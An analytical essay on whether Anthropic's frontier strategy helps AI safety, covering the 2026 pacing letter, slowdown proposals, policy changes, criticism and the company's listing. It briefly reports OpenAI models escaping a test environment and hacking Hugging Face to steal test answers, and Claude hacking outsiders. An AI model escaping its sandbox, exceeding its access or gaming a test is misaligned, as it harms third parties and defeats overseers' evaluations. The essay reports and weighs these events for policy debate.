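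In July 2026, a year after the interview, employees of several AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that it had 1,134 signatures on the first day, and it soon had more than 1,200. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. The letter described the prisoner's dilemma that Karnofsky had said did not exist, with each company and country under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down.

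The signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that they did not ask any company to slow down yet. Support varied by company. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a tally in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, and notes the absence of Musk's company SpaceX, which had taken over his AI lab xAI. Employees who didn't sign may still have agreed, but the letter is better evidence about safety-minded staff than about rivals eager to race.

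An accident that OpenAI disclosed earlier that month had helped change the mood. OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test. In his September essay, Amodei argued for slowing down because of this accident and because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace, and that their governments then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

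The replies came the same day, 12 September. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, notes that Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. On 30 November Amodei outlined a law that would require outside testing, let the government block dangerous training, and make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called that day for shared limits, and Hassabis backed a proposed global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

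One of the two Americans Karnofsky had named thus said in public what Karnofsky thought he didn't believe. That counts against the claim that nobody would support a joint slowdown, but it is easy to praise a slowdown when nobody expects one soon. Praising one may even serve a company's interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and a slowdown that preserves the current ranking benefits the leader. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and start-ups can't. His complaint has some force against compulsory audits, which are a fixed cost, but less against limits on the most advanced training, which would mainly restrict the companies asking for them.

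Karnofsky's argument holds up better between countries. Berkowitz saw no similar change of heart in China. Amodei accepted that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. Trump opposed a slowdown because he thought it threatened that lead, according to Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* (2026). The eager player that refuses a deal may be a government, and Camp B needs governments to write the laws it wants.

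### What their companies did

In September Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for a law. Anthropic has since partly done so. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company postponed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 technical staff to work such as alignment. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. The company has also begun to work with embedded evaluators.

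Anthropic gave something up by taking these steps, which makes them better evidence than an essay, but it seems to have given up little so far. Customers kept the models they already had, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares rose on the news. Anthropic also adopted a waiting period before it uses a new model to improve later ones. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reported that the wait is 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei wants the law to impose. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would behave like this, slowing down a little on its own and offering to slow down much more if its rivals had to do the same.

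Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that OpenAI paused model training after the Hugging Face breach. That shows a company will stop when its own systems frighten it, which is different from stopping because others have agreed to. Altman also promised in September to give independent evaluators the same access that Anthropic had offered. Musk and Hassabis replied too, but did not commit their companies to anything as definite.

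The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. But VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Nobody had offered the companies a precise deal, either. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argued in November that nobody knew what pacing would mean in practice or how to enforce it. Until somebody works that out, eager and reluctant rivals can endorse the idea equally warmly without having to slow down.

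## Can a company at the frontier stay safety-focused and improve its rivals?

Karnofsky's case for staying in the race depends on what a careful company can do only from inside it. The record so far partly supports him. Anthropic has probably led other companies to adopt safety policies sooner than they otherwise would have. But it has also loosened some of its own commitments, and some early allies now think it makes the race more dangerous.

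### What only a competitor can do

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky described three ways for a competitive AI company to reduce risk. One is to develop safety measures that are practical enough for rivals to copy. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, for example, make it much harder to trick a model into giving help it should refuse. Once one company shows that such a measure barely affects its product, the others have less excuse for not using it.

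A company can also make responsibility an advantage in recruiting. If talented people prefer to work somewhere careful, rivals that want to hire them must become more careful too, and may invent safety measures of their own. This is part of what Anthropic calls the "race to the top". A company can also publish how its models behave in tests and in ordinary use, which helps regardless of what its competitors do.

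Karnofsky compares the first approach to Open Philanthropy's work on farm animals. Many advocates had been handing out leaflets against eating meat and hoping for an eventual ban on factory farming. The foundation instead paid for campaigns that asked grocers and fast-food chains to pledge to sell only cage-free eggs. A handful of protesters was often enough, because the change was cheap for the company compared with bad publicity. Karnofsky thinks companies have kept perhaps half or more of the pledges, and he calls the campaigns the foundation's most successful programme. In AI too, he doesn't want to neglect cheap improvements while waiting for government rules.

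The comparison supports low-burden standards better than it supports joining the race. The advocates worked out a standard and pressed companies from outside to adopt it, without selling eggs themselves. A competitive AI company has a role that no egg producer needed to play, because it is hard to learn how burdensome a safety measure is without trying it on a leading model. But somebody still has to press the companies that refuse. Partly kept pledges also spare many hens, whereas one careless AI company might endanger everyone. Karnofsky answers that partial adoption would still help, since responsible companies could use their own AIs to detect and counter dangerous ones.

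### Joining a company while wanting to restrain it

Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy at the end of October 2025, after researching AI risk there for almost seven years. He took a job at Anthropic, starting in mid-November, to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* explains that this might be the best way for him to help, and that he wanted to see up close how a company builds such systems. He expected Anthropic to do more good than harm, mainly because it was unusually likely to share evidence of danger and support suitable regulation. But he distrusted any argument that relied on the company doing such things at great commercial cost.

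He also put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thought Anthropic might be the company that causes it. He supports what he calls "capability restraint", meaning enforceable global limits on AI development until researchers understand far better how to make superintelligence safe. He thinks this is consistent with working for Anthropic, because restraint gives researchers time for safety work that somebody has to do, and a company can argue for restraint from inside the industry. Like Karnofsky, he thinks some rivals would push ahead if Anthropic closed. He can still imagine a time when it should drop out, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

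One reader called Carlsmith's post "a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and suggested that he campaign for an international treaty instead. Another thought he had simply weighed the same arguments differently. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly object that 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, kept recommending Anthropic to engineers after the company had turned towards selling its models to businesses and the military.

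Carlsmith accepts that someone who joins a harmful organisation will, by default, add to the harm. He replies that a particular job can instead help reduce it. This is a good defence of his own job and of research into how models deceive people, but a much weaker defence of engineering work that makes models more capable. That difference is a reason for 80,000 Hours to recommend particular jobs rather than companies. Carlsmith also concedes that Anthropic may be absorbing too much of the field's talent, which could encourage groupthink and make people reluctant to criticise the company. Karnofsky does not think that everyone who cares about AI safety should work there.

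### Did rivals follow?

The best evidence for a race to the top is the Responsible Scaling Policy, in which Anthropic describes how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023, before any other company had such a policy. Eleven others have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and lawmakers have drawn on them for regulation, including in California. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the policy's third version, credits Anthropic with getting OpenAI and DeepMind to write theirs. Governments were also asking for such policies by late 2023, so Anthropic was not the only influence.

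In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) calls the company's strategy deeply flawed but concedes that Anthropic has "probably counterfactually improved" some of its competitors' safety practices, meaning they would probably have been worse without it. A newer example is OpenAI's promise in September to match Anthropic's offer of access for outside evaluators.

But in February 2026 Anthropic weakened the policy that the others had copied. It had promised to hold back any model it could not show to be safe. The third version of the policy allows it to release such a model if a competitor has already released a comparable one. Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, including when other developers would not make similar commitments. GovAI thought it was better for Anthropic to be honest about these limits than to make a promise it would not keep, but worried that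 rivals would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. If they do, Anthropic's influence on its rivals will help to undo the safety commitments it had helped to spread.

### Calvin's criticisms and Amodei's answer

The fullest public argument over Anthropic's record took place in October 2026, after the press obtained a draft AI safety bill that the company had shown to congressional offices. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, listed nine things that he thought a safety-focused company would not have done. Amodei answered at length on 21 October. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Calvin's list and Amodei's.

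| Calvin's criticisms | Amodei's reply |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is designing its own chips, has made deals for $500 billion of computing power, spends heavily on using AI to speed up AI research, and lets Claude "lead" 26% of AI development tasks. | These are ordinary business and began before his call to slow down. |
| It dropped its commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. It also wrote a second, weaker framework with no binding rules on using models inside the company. | The company needs flexibility. |
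| It told Congress that a misconfiguration, rather than misaligned goals, best explained incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders, then retreated from this. It remarked that "you can't do safety from second place". Its draft bill would override parts of state law and make it hard for the government to block a dangerous model. | The company could have handled these better, and he takes responsibility. |

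Amodei's first reply answers a charge of hypocrisy but not a charge of racing, because $500 billion of computing power speeds up AI regardless of when the company ordered it. His second reply describes the problem Calvin was complaining about. A commitment is useful to outsiders because it limits a company's flexibility when keeping it becomes hard. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, who said the draft bill did not include everything the company wanted in law. Mowshowitz answered that lawmakers naturally treat a draft as a request.

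Amodei's main defence was his own list of nine steps that had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. The company had helped pass SB 53, California's AI safety law, when supporting regulation was politically risky. It had published a policy proposal and long reports on its models, backed controls on chip exports, refused to sell to companies under Chinese control, clashed with the Pentagon and given 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. It also had unusually strict safeguards against biological weapons.

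*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had Mythos, a class of models with strong hacking abilities, in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had better safeguards. Until then, only a few partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei thought the delay had probably used up much of a lead of several months.

Mowshowitz agreed that the steps had been costly, though he thought other considerations had forced Anthropic to take several of them. They are good evidence that the company will give up money for safety, but weaker evidence of a race to the top, which also requires rivals to follow. SB 53 made them do so by law. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI was withdrawing its support for export controls while Anthropic maintained its own. Amodei said that rivals sometimes win customers by pointing to Anthropic's strict biological safeguards.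 Caution may therefore drive away customers while it attracts staff, and Karnofsky's recruiting argument covers only the second effect.

### What Anthropic said about pushing the frontier

Many early supporters believed that Anthropic would stay close behind the leading companies without overtaking them. That belief goes back to *Core Views on AI Safety*, a 2023 essay in which Anthropic explained its strategy. The company said it began offering Claude to the public once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This describes a decision to hold back, but it is not a promise never to lead.

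The more serious claim is that Anthropic made such a promise in private. Carlsmith writes that there is at least some evidence that early investors thought it had. That evidence concerns their impressions, and other people's impressions varied. One forum user recalled an employee saying the company wanted to be near the front of the pack but not at the front. Another employee, who had looked into the strategy before joining, had never thought Anthropic would refuse to advance the state of the art.

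By 2026 Anthropic was among the leaders, and Amodei told Calvin that the race to the top was "hugely more effective" if the company practising it was at the frontier. Carlsmith thinks one broken promise would be a reason to expect others, but distinguishes breaking a promise from benefiting from a sincere reluctance that later gives way. The distinction matters more for judging Anthropic's honesty than for deciding whether to fund the company or work there, because in both cases the company gave up its restraint under competition.

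### Is there a lead to spend?

CA23 argues that Anthropic's real plan, judging by its actions, is to race to the most capable AI it can still control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. Anthropic would then finish developing far more powerful AI and gamble on using it for one decisive act to make the world safe. This is Karnofsky's mixed case of moving fast now to slow down later. CA23 concedes that the plan might be best if the risk of misalignment is negligible, and that few other plans are as complete.

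The main practical objection is that Anthropic will probably have a lead of less than a month when it needs one. If so, the six-week delay to training its next model would alone use up that lead, and the pause would achieve little unless rivals paused too. Amodei's account of Mythos suggests that the company can build a longer lead, but that such a lead disappears quickly. By October, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

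A company can be better than its rivals and still do harm. One critic roughly scores each dollar given to an average AI company at −100 and each dollar given to Anthropic at −75. These scores are only the critic's opinion, but if they are right, supporters of Anthropic need to establish that each extra dollar it receives takes more than 75 cents away from average companies. Karnofsky expects rivals to take up the investment if Anthropic leaves, which suggests that much of the money would go to them anyway. But if Anthropic's success draws new money into AI, that money does net harm on this scale.

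### The stock market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company raised a record $81.3 billion from the offering and another $26 billion privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). It was worth $1.75 trillion at the end of that day, according to Huamani's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Amodei called the pull between safety and progress one of the company's "central tensions". He compared recent advances to a car that used to go at 60 miles an hour and could now go at 200, and said Anthropic might choose to drive at 90, which is still 50% faster than before.

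Shareholders have more reason to want 200. A trust meant to protect the company's mission is one safeguard against them. A reader of Carlsmith's post understood that the trust controlled three of the five board seats in November 2024, but that a large enough majority of shareholders might be able to change its powers. Anthropic was still cautious soon after the listing. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that, eleven days after the listing, the company announced it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up.

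By then many former allies had turned against Anthropic. The day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety signed the "MisAnthropic Statement", which accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. The centre announced this in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned in September. Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that many researchers he knows think Anthropic "is the most likely company to get everyone killed". A spokesperson replied that Anthropic was still trying to show that careful AI development can succeed commercially.

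Adler's remark is striking but is little evidence of how many researchers agree. Nate Soares of MIRI made a more precise complaint in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He was unsure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because others would build it less safely, but he argued that anyone who does so has a duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. Amodei's calls for regulation go some way towards meeting that duty, but the draft bill counts against him.

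### Who can judge Anthropic independently?

Moskovitz and Tuna, who had paid for the 2017 grant to OpenAI, were also among Anthropic's earliest investors, and Moskovitz sat in on board meetings without a vote. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) reproduces a New York Times article in which he said the couple had invested "to promote safety, not racing". He wanted Anthropic and every other frontier company to slow down. Early in 2025 the couple moved their stake, now worth billions of dollars, to a nonprofit that their spokesman would not name. The transfer means they will not profit personally from selling the shares, but the nonprofit still gains when Anthropic does well, and outsiders cannot tell whom it supports.

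Karnofsky's position is harder to separate from the company's, because he is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He gave the marriage as one reason for joining, since a nonprofit's main advantage is its neutrality and nobody would have seen him as neutral, "and rightly so". Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that he then led the work on the weaker version of the Responsible Scaling Policy. His reasons for the change may be sound, but he had a large financial interest in the outcome.

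Critics argue that such ties also compromise the funders of AI safety work. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, denied that it takes sides between AI companies. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", he said in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), adding that companies shouldn't necessarily regulate themselves. Moskovitz's public call for Anthropic to slow down also counts against Elmore's charge, since he and Tuna have supplied most of Coefficient's money. Coefficient could have turned down her group for many reasons, and her accusation does not establish which one applied.

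The conflict may grow as Anthropic's founders and employees give their money away. The company's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Early in 2026, Transformer estimated that this would come to about $37.8 billion. After its first day of trading, Anthropic was worth more than four times what investors had valued it at when Transformer made that estimate. Smith expects Coefficient to be one of the main channels for such gifts. Karnofsky has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies, their executives and the people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, accepts money from large AI companies, and several other safety nonprofits have published no policy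 on gifts from AI companies' employees.
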